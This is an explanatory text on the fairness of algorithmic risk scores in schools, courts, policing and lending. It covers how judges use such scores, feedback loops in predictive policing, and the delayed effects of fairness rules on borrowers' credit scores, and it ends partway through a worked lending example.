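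Nevada used to give schools extra money for pupils from low-income families. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that the state had switched to distributing the money using a score from the software company Infinite Campus, which used dozens of factors to estimate how likely each pupil was to struggle. The number of pupils classed as "at risk" fell from more than 270,000 to fewer than 65,000.

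Much of a drop like this comes from the cutoff, which officials have to choose themselves. A definition based on poverty also serves a different purpose from one based on the risk of not graduating. A poor pupil with good attendance may be likely to graduate and still need a free meal or a quiet place to study. An accurate prediction that she will graduate is a weak reason to take money away from her school, especially if that money is helping her do well.

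### When colleges predict who will succeed

Colleges use similar predictions to decide which students need support, and sometimes whom to admit. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on a national sample of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school.

| Type of mistake | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
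|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Earned no degree, but the model predicted success | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

The same model, with the same errors, can give different groups the stronger complaint depending on how a college uses its predictions. If the college uses them for admissions, the top row shows the people harmed. Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated are more likely to lose a place or have an adviser steer them toward an easier subject. If the college uses them to offer tutoring, the bottom row matters more. White and Asian students who are going to fail are much more likely to miss out on help, because the model predicts that they will do well.

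### Judges and risk scores in Virginia

Public debate about risk scores in court has mostly been about whether they are biased. *Judging Risk* argues that this debate has neglected how judges use the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found through interviews and observation that court staff have mixed opinions of the scores and that some use them much more than others.

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which threatened to fill its prisons. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state adopted risk scores to keep some nonviolent offenders out of them. From the early 2000s, a nonviolent offender with a low enough score got a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail. For sex offenders, judges could exceed the usual sentencing range if the score was high. Judges could ignore the scores in both cases.

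*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders on either side of the cutoffs, as Perdomo and colleagues did with pupils. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

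Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after it began. The scores led judges to punish people with low scores less and people with high scores more, but the overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders did not change. They found no clear evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

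One reason is that judges disagreed with the scores about young people. Age is among the strongest predictors of new crime, so young offenders got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The policy raised young offenders' chance of going to prison or jail by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A study that counts leniency toward young people as mistaken prediction will therefore exaggerate how badly judges predict. Stevenson and Doleac think this may apply to the New York bail study, which estimated large gains from using an algorithm.

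Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the policy widened racial gaps across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Racial gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

These two kinds of departure deserve different responses. Many people believe that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, and a judge can defend that view openly. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for giving a white defendant more mercy than a Black defendant with the same score. Requiring judges to follow the scores would prevent both. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

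### Judges and bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*. In 2011 its tool gave defendants between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer phoned the judge to describe the case and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within minutes.

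In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still require it if they gave a reason, and a few words were enough. The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, before and after the law.

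The share of decisions that released people without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 30%. Part of the rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 81% of cases. In the 2025 version of the paper, Albright adjusts for this and estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% relative to the earlier rate for cases near the cutoff.

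The recommendation added little to what judges could already work out from the risk level. Albright suggests that it protected judges, because those who followed it could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers related evidence that public pressure affects judges. Just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or committed new offenses changed little, so the extra detention seems to have done little to improve safety.

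Kentucky's recommendation did not help everyone equally. The table combines Albright's estimates with figures from her slides on the same study.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release without money bail if judges had followed the risk levels exactly | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Actual release without money bail after the law | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| Estimated effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |

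Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate for white defendants was about 10 percentage points higher, even when compared with Black defendants who had identical scores.

Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Suppose one judge has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and another has 50 of each. Both release 30% of defendants without money bail. After the law takes effect, the first judge raises the rate to 50% for everyone and the second changes nothing. The combined rate is then 43% for white defendants and 33% for Black defendants, though each judge treats both groups the same. In Kentucky, judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less protection from political criticism in racially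 mixed places, but the pattern is hard to separate from differences between rural and urban counties.

An auditor who checked only the scores would have missed this gap, because it appeared among people with the same score, and one who checked each judge separately would have missed most of it.

The overall change was also smaller than lawmakers might have hoped. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after the law, but the gain later wore off. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* finds that releases of any kind rose by only 4 points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 63% to 67%. Some people who would previously have paid to get out were now released without paying, which helped them but didn't reduce the number of people in jail by much. The median judge still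 overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

Kentucky had more success with a separate program that took the decision away from judges and automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that the program cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison with the earlier reform, which gave judges a recommendation, is loose because these cases were less serious, but it suggests how much judges' discretion had limited that reform.

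Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice* that judges in New York City often depart from the recommendations they receive, and do so unevenly by race. Judges' discretion can also lead to racial disparities when no score is used. Shang describes a 2017 Massachusetts reform that required judges to consider what defendants could afford to pay, after which pretrial detention fell by 40% for white people and by 3.1% for Black people.

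### State v. Loomis

The court in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores, reasoned roughly that the scores pose little threat to defendants' rights because judges have so much discretion.

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took his sex into account.

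The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence without it. Reports that contain a score must also include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS treats minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

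These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who would have given four years may see a high score, decide on six and cite the defendant's criminal record. The record would support six years on its own, so nobody could tell that the score had added two. Stevenson and Doleac could detect the influence of scores in Virginia only by comparing many similar defendants.

### Trials in which only some judges see the score

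Randomized trials make that comparison more reliable. In Dane County, Wisconsin, half of eligible defendants in custody had a Public Safety Assessment at their first court appearance over two and a half years (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) found that seeing the assessment did not significantly improve judges' decisions about cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges' decisions.

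This result should temper expectations based on studies of algorithms working alone, but it doesn't show that scores are always useless to judges. A tool's effect on judges can vary from place to place. In the Utah trial, seeing the same assessment made judges somewhat less likely to set cash bail, although they worked only from paper files.

### Judging effects instead of predictions

Some researchers conclude from evidence like this that fairness should be judged by the effects of actions rather than the quality of predictions.

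1. People have a claim to fair treatment in the things that affect their lives, such as jail or help at school.
2. A score affects these things only through what someone does with it.
3. The same score can lead to different actions for different groups, and the same action can help one group more than another.
4. Equal error rates or calibration therefore cannot show that a system treats people fairly.

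Kentucky's judges supply good evidence for the third premise. A school example shows why prediction and benefit can come apart even when everyone follows the score. Let Y(1) be whether a pupil would graduate with a tutor, and Y(0) whether the same pupil would graduate without one. A dropout score estimates P(Y(0) = 1) at best. To decide who should get a tutor, the school needs to know

P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1).

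Suppose the school has 100 places for tutoring and three groups of 100 pupils.

| Main difficulty | Graduate without a tutor | Graduate with a tutor | Extra graduates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long illness | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Behind in mathematics | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| None | 95 | 97 | 2 |

If the school assigns tutors using a perfect risk score, they go to the pupils who are ill, and the school gains 2 graduates instead of 15. Those pupils need home lessons or a later deadline rather than a tutor. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) compares the task to medical diagnosis, in which a doctor has to find out what is wrong before choosing a treatment. Knowing only that a patient is likely to get worse is rarely enough to choose one.

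*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats the introduction of a score as a change of policy and proposes that organizations evaluate it like any other program, by comparing results with what would have happened otherwise. Without a score, a court would rely on judges' own views and a housing office might use a priority list, and those methods can also be biased. The comparison should also include the cost, since money spent on software could have paid for counselors.

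The main objection is that effects are much harder to estimate than errors. An auditor who has scores and outcomes can calculate a false positive rate in an afternoon. To measure an effect, the auditor has to estimate what would have happened under a different decision, and wait for the results. If about 70% of high-risk pupils normally graduate, then by a standard rule of thumb a trial needs about 1,300 pupils in each half to detect a 5-point improvement reliably, and about 8,400 to detect a 2-point improvement. Detecting a 5-point difference in benefit between two racial groups of equal size takes about four times as many pupils as detecting a 5-point benefit overall. Many school districts are too small for this.

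Risk scores are often introduced alongside other reforms, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* acknowledges that their effects are difficult to separate. Far fewer people were in jail awaiting trial after New Jersey's 2017 bail reform, for example, but risk scores were only one part of that reform.

The paper responds that organizations can learn about a tool's effects from both experiments and ordinary records, and that measuring its accuracy is no substitute. Cutoffs like those in Wisconsin and Virginia make it possible to compare people just above and just below them. Organizations can also give staff access to a tool at random. In one large trial of this kind, employment caseworkers saw which job program was likely to help each client most but largely ignored the advice, which a test of the tool's accuracy would not have revealed.

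The case for measuring the effects of risk scores, and not just their accuracy, is convincing, but predictions still need to be checked. An organization can test a score before using it on anyone, while evidence about effects arrives after some people have already been harmed. A program with good average effects can also be unfair. A court might reduce crime by jailing many people who would not have reoffended, and those people would still have a complaint. Evidence about effects can inform decisions about how to distribute benefits fairly, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether a tutoring program should aim for equal gains or equal graduation rates.

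Good predictions therefore cannot prove a system fair, as the fourth premise states, though poor ones can still be a reason to reject it. The practical obstacles to running an experiment are also smaller in schools than in courts. Wisconsin's counselors rarely had time for everyone, so when two pupils had nearly the same score, a school could have chosen at random which to help first and recorded what help each one got. Across the whole state, this would have produced far more evidence than the 1,888 pupils near the cutoff did, and no pupil would have lost help that the school had the staff to give.

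## How decisions change later data and later lives

When a school chooses which pupils to help this year, it also shapes the records it will use to choose next year. **Feedback** is the effect of today's decisions on the data used in later decisions, or on the people those decisions are about. Changes in the data need different remedies from changes in the people, as the example of policing shows.

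Suppose police double their patrols in one neighborhood and record twice as many drug offenses there, although residents use drugs no more than before. A score trained on those records will exaggerate the neighborhood's crime. Now suppose someone the police arrest loses his job as a result and starts stealing. The arrest has made him more likely to commit crimes, so a later score that rates him a higher risk may be accurate, and correcting the records would not help him. Residents may also adapt to the patrols by moving their drug use indoors, even if police never stop them.

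Policing decisions can greatly change arrest records without any software. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) describes how arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after police changed their strategy on the drug. Most of the arrests were in predominantly Black and Latino neighborhoods. Public use is very unlikely to have risen 21-fold over the same period.

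When people adapt to a score, they can make it a better or worse measure. A borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score becomes a safer borrower, but paying to join a stranger's old credit card account raises the score without making the borrower any safer. The people who produce the data adapt too. Isaac cites a Chicago study that found teachers or administrators cheated on standardized tests in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year.

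### The Oakland simulation

Isaac and the statistician Kristian Lum published an influential simulation of feedback in 2016. They asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, looked for drug crime with PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. PredPol divides a city into small boxes and gives each one a predicted crime rate:

predicted rate = μ + the sum of θω e^(−ωt) over past crimes in the box.

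Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate and t is the time since each recorded crime. A new record raises the prediction immediately, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. In total, each record adds θ expected crimes, so if θ is 0.2, five records add one expected crime. The formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company called it race-neutral.

To measure drug crime without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a 2011 national health survey with a simulated population of Oakland to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-meter square. Users lived all over the city, but police records of drug crime clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white, low-income areas.

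Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. A column from the American Mathematical Society points out that this disparity appears even if extra patrols never lead to extra arrests. In a second simulation, the researchers added this feedback by giving each targeted square an extra 20% chance per day that officers would discover more crime. The gap between the predictions for those squares and for the rest of the city then widened.

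Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crimes and that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession rather than sale, which makes home addresses a reasonable guide. She also said the feedback result would hold wherever drug users lived, because it requires only that police find more crime in the places they target.

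That reply is correct, but the 20% figure was an assumption, so the second simulation shows what the formula does with extra records, not how many extra records real patrols produce. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for police.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this kind of feedback with an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and each ball represents a recorded crime in one district. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols that ball's district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball for that district goes into the urn.

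Suppose the districts have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds one crime on every visit. The urn starts with one ball for each district, and by chance the officer draws A on the first three mornings.

| Morning | Records for A | Records for B | Chance of patrolling A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

By the fourth morning, A has four times as much recorded crime as B, but only because the officer has never been to B. The chance that the first three visits all go to the same district is one half, compared with one quarter if the officer chose by tossing a coin each morning.

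More patrols do not correct the mistake. A's share of the records eventually settles at a level determined by luck. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with at least 90% of the patrols. Starting with more records reduces the role of luck but preserves any earlier bias. If police begin with 20 records from A and 10 from B only because they used to patrol A twice as often, A will on average continue to receive two thirds of the patrols indefinitely.

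When the districts differ in crime, even slightly, the imbalance keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the patrols will eventually all go to B. Suppose B already has 80% of the records. Its share of new records will be

(0.11 × 80) / (0.10 × 20 + 0.11 × 80) = 81.5%,

which pushes its total share above 80%. The same thing happens at any other share, so B's lead has no natural limit.

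Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one district, however. If the two districts start with equal records, B's records would typically have to grow by a factor of about 100 billion before they outnumbered A's by ten to one. This happens faster if crime rates differ more or old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with different levels of drug use, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. By the end of 1,000 simulated days, patrols went only to the district with more drug use, which had just 56.7% of the two districts' total.

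### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find, and more of them in the places officers visit most. Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime, and an officer finds a crime on half of all visits but goes to A 90% of the time.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits in 1,000 days | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 450 | 50 |
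| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 45 | 45 |

The records now correctly show equal crime in both districts. Police could also keep every record and divide each district's total by its share of patrols, which gives 500 for each. Lenders that approve some applicants at random can use the same correction.

Both methods require at least a few patrols in every district and assume that officers who visit a district find crime at its true rate. If officers in A search people for drugs and officers in B do not, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail in this case.

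Residents' crime reports also reduce the problem, because people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, A has 47.6% of the crime but without them eventually gets no patrols. If reports count as much as officers' discoveries and are equally accurate, A gets 46.4% of the patrols under Ensign and colleagues' equations, close to its share of the crime.

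Residents don't report crime equally everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. Leaving the crimes that officers discover themselves out of the data would not fix this problem.

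### What happened when police used the software

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm behind PredPol or a police analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

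The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days that used the algorithm's boxes and days that used the analysts' boxes. Arrests were about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes, but crime was also roughly twice as high there. The share of crimes that led to an arrest was similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third.

This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more racially unequal than analysts did. It doesn't show whether the analysts' choices were fair. It also can't show feedback that builds up over years, because the two methods alternated from day to day in the same neighborhoods. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, which depend less on where officers go than drug arrests do. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders carried out this research themselves.

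In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol in its ordinary work. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used to place its prediction boxes. The software kept calculating boxes from the original set of crimes, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers had seen before the change with similar boxes they did not see afterwards.

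Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, with no comparable benefit for Black people. There was also weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion.

These results suggest that feedback can go in either direction. A patrol that prevents a robbery also prevents a record of it, which lowers the software's next prediction for that box. A patrol that leads to a traffic arrest adds a record. The software in Jabri's study used serious crimes such as robbery and car theft, so its feedback would tend to move patrols elsewhere. That could mislead the police, since a box may look safe only because officers keep going there, just as a pupil may look low-risk only because of tutoring.

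Removing the software would not remove feedback either. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback with both predictive software and ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. The predictive software was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the excess patrols went to white neighborhoods.

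Neither Jabri nor Brantingham and colleagues followed a system for years as it learned from its own records. Researchers have measured how patrols affect crime and arrests, but have studied runaway feedback only in simulations. Many of the original systems have also disappeared; a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) said that the first applications of predictive policing "have come and gone".

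### When a loan leaves the borrower worse off

When decisions change people's actual chances, better records can't solve the problem. A loan can help someone build a good credit history or leave them with a default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether lending rules meant to help a disadvantaged group might lower its credit scores.

In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. The score of a refused applicant doesn't change. If p is the chance of repayment, the average effect of a loan is

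75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150 points.

A borrower gains points on average only if p, the chance of repaying, is above 2/3. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

The bank has its own break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, it breaks even when p = 4(1 − p), which is a repayment probability of 0.80. If it loses ten times as much, the break-even point is 10/11, or about 0.91. In both cases, a bank that only wants profit refuses some people whom a loan would help on average, but never lends to anyone whom a loan would hurt on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more can therefore do good at first, but do harm if it expands lending too far.

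Liu and colleagues use an outcome curve, which plots a group's average change in score against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve rises as long as the next person approved has more than a 2/3 chance of repaying, and then it falls. Where the curve is below zero, lending has lowered the group's average score.

The table describes an invented population in which 82% of people belong to a larger group and 18% to a smaller one. It divides each group into fifths by score, starting with the highest.

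| Fifth of the group | Chance of repaying, larger group | Chance of repaying, smaller group | Effect of a loan, smaller group | Smaller group's average change if the bank lends down to this fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% | 92% | +57 | +11.4 |
| 2 | 97% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.9 |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | −37.5 | +5.4 |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | −60 | −6.6 |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | −105 | −27.6 |

The last column shows the outcome curve. In both settings, a profit-seeking bank would lend only to the top fifth of the smaller group, which would raise that group's average score by 11.4 points.

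Demographic parity requires a bank to approve both groups at the same rate. When a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it wants to lend to 80% of the larger group. Because that group is most of its business, the most profitable way to satisfy the rule is to approve 80% of the smaller group too, and the smaller group's average score falls by 6.6 points. When a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank wants to lend to only the top 40% of the larger group, so it approves 40% of the smaller group. The smaller group's average score then rises by 12.9 points, more than it would without the rule.

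Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit data for Black and white people. In the first setting, demographic parity led to so many loans that the average score of Black borrowers fell. In the second, the bank was so cautious with everyone that demographic parity did not increase lending enough to lower that average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either setting.

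Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity causes harm in some cases where demographic parity does not. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximizing profit. A fairness rule is more likely to help when a bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay, because the bank then lends too little to them.

The model's figures of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and a different ratio would move the point where loans start to do harm. In the model, a refusal does the applicant no harm, although in reality it might mean losing a car and then a job. The repayment chances, like the profit figures of Hardt and colleagues, count falling behind on any account as a default, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm from extra lending.

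Still, the basic warning is sound, because an approval is not always a benefit. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the disadvantaged group's approval rate directly, at the level that raises the group's scores most while limiting the bank's lost profit. In the invented example that rate is 40%. The bank would need to know how loans affect people, but so would anyone who claims that demographic parity helps borrowers.

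### When the fairer rule also helps the lender

In November 2026, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo used a similar model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked when a lending rule that looks worse for the lender today turns out to be better for the lender after borrowers' scores have changed, a question they call "complementary" to the earlier work.

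A lender can profit overall from making a loan on which it expects to lose money, because the borrower may return. Suppose a lender gains $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, and an applicant has a 78% chance of repaying. The lender expects to lose $10 on this loan, so it would normally refuse. But suppose that if the applicant repays, the chance of repaying the next loan rises to 86%, which gives that loan an expected profit of $30. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next loan and lose nothing more. The expected profit from the second loan is therefore 0.78 × $30, or $23.40, which more than covers the $10 loss. The applicant's credit score also rises by 25.5 points on average in the model of Liu and colleagues.

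Valdrighi and colleagues generalize this reasoning. They compare how much weight a lender gives to fairness relative to its own losses, after one round of changes in scores. Under certain conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could always have reduced its losses or improved on the fairness measure, without worsening the other, by giving fairness more weight.

The conditions depend on how the lender pursues fairness. One approach, called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, improves approvals for the worst-off group without lowering any other group's approval rate. It works if approving a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than a refusal would. If the lender counts only profits and losses on actual loans, this is true whenever repayment improves a borrower's chance of repaying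 again. If fairness is measured only among people who would repay, a refusal must also not lower a person's score more than a default would.

Another approach narrows the gap between groups. The lender can do this partly by refusing more people in the advantaged group, but it must also gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

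The researchers tested both approaches on the 2003 credit data, with a population that was 88% white and 12% Black. Repayment raised a borrower's credit score by 75 points, and default lowered it by 150. In the Rawlsian version, the lender's later losses fell as it approved more Black applicants. Using a cutoff of about 580 for them instead of 655 was better for the lender, and the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. When the lender narrowed the gap instead, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to as much as 700. Because most applicants were white, the higher cutoff cost the lender more than it gained from Black borrowers.

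However, more approvals do not necessarily help borrowers. The simulated lender broke even at a repayment chance of about 0.83. Lending to people with a chance between 0.67 and 0.83 would raise their scores on average, but lending to people below 0.67 would lower them, even if the measure of fairness kept improving. Both sides can therefore be confident of gaining only if the lender relaxes its cutoff modestly.

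The comparison also leaves out the lender's losses in the first round. These are small for applicants just below break-even, but they could outweigh the later gains if the lender lowers the cutoff a lot. An applicant who repays might also take the next loan from a competitor, in which case the first lender would have taken the risk without getting the later gains.

A lender that judges itself by accuracy can get better results because its borrowers have become less likely to repay. By this measure, refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a mistake. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. Suppose also that if it makes the loan and the applicant defaults, their chance of repaying a later loan drops to 10%. The lender can then refuse this person and be right 90% of the time.

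Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which defaults lowered scores and nothing could raise them. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell while the lender's accuracy rose. A lender that counted only gains and losses on its loans saw no such improvement. A school or court that judges a system only by its accuracy faces the same danger, since the outcomes of pupils whom a school has given up on may become very easy to predict.

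### What detention, credit and school places do to people

All of these lending results depend on the researchers' assumed values for how much a decision changes a person. Other researchers have measured such effects directly, usually by comparing similar people who happened to get different decisions. Their studies cover single steps of the cycle in which a decision changes a person and that change affects the next decision. The full cycle has been studied mainly in simulations.

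| Field | Measured | Only simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Effect of patrols on crime and arrests nearby | Patrols that concentrate further over years |
| Bail | Effect of detention on convictions and jobs | Effect of release rules on groups' later risk |
| Lending | Effect of an extra loan on the borrower | Effect of fairness rules on groups' later scores |
| Education | Effect of admission on students near a cutoff | Effect of selection rules on groups' later results |

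*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County who happened to get strict or lenient bail judges. Release before trial lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer people pleaded guilty. It raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points. Detention had no clear net effect on future crime, because more crime afterwards offset the crimes it prevented before trial.

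Detention can change both a person's prospects and their criminal record. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail has a conviction that tools such as the PSA will count in any later case. Their risk score can rise even if detention has not made them more likely to commit a crime. Simulations of lending do not capture this effect, because refusing someone a loan does not add a default to their credit record.

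The evidence on whether access to credit helps borrowers is mixed. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that reconsidered a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans cost about 200% a year, yet the reconsidered applicants did better on several measures, including employment and income. In *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (2019), however, Skiba and Tobacman compared Americans whose scores were just above or just below a payday lender's cutoff and found that access to the loans roughly doubled the rate of bankruptcy.

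No single pair of numbers like +75 and −150 could describe both results. The effect of a loan depends on its price, what the borrower uses it for and what happens if they can't repay. The same fairness rule could help people by widening access to cheap car loans and hurt them by widening access to payday loans.

School places also vary in value. *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (Zimmerman, 2014) studied applicants near the minimum grades for a public university in Florida. Those who were admitted because they just met the minimum earned about 22% more 8 to 14 years after high school. Many of those who just missed it did not go to any university. But *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) found that pupils who narrowly got into selective public schools in Boston and New York learned little more than those who narrowly missed out.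 Getting into a better school seems to matter most when the alternative is much worse.

Most of this evidence comes from people near a cutoff, or from defendants about whom judges disagree, so it supports small changes to a rule better than large ones. In the first setting of Liu and colleagues, demographic parity caused harm by extending loans to people far below the usual cutoff, whom these comparisons hardly cover. A lender could learn more about them by offering small loans to a random few and tracking their income and other debts as well as their repayments.

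## Fairness across a sequence of decisions

Researchers usually describe the feedback between a bank's loans and its customers' credit scores as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, explain its main parts with the example of a lender:

- The state is the borrower's current situation, such as income or a credit score.
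- The action is what the lender does, here approving or refusing a loan.
- The transitions are the chances of moving to each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- The reward is what the lender gains in that round, such as its profit.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Unless the state includes borrowers' history, two borrowers with a score of 640 therefore count as identical, even if one has climbed from 580 and the other has fallen from 700.

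A **policy** is a rule that says which action to take for each person or situation. A **sequential decision policy** acts repeatedly, and each action can change the situations that follow. The best policy for the lender earns the most over all rounds:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the first round, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

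### A cutoff that depends on the number of rounds

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying costs the bank 0.25 units on average:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25.

A bank that considers only this loan should refuse it. But suppose repayment would raise the applicant's chance to 85% for all later loans, each of which is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 units. If a default on the first loan ends the relationship, the bank has a 75% chance of getting to make the later loans. Without discounting, its expected total is

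−0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 × (number of later loans).

| Loans in total | Expected total for the bank | Lowest repayment chance worth accepting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.25 | 80% |
| 2 | −0.0625 | 76% |
| 3 | +0.125 | 73% |

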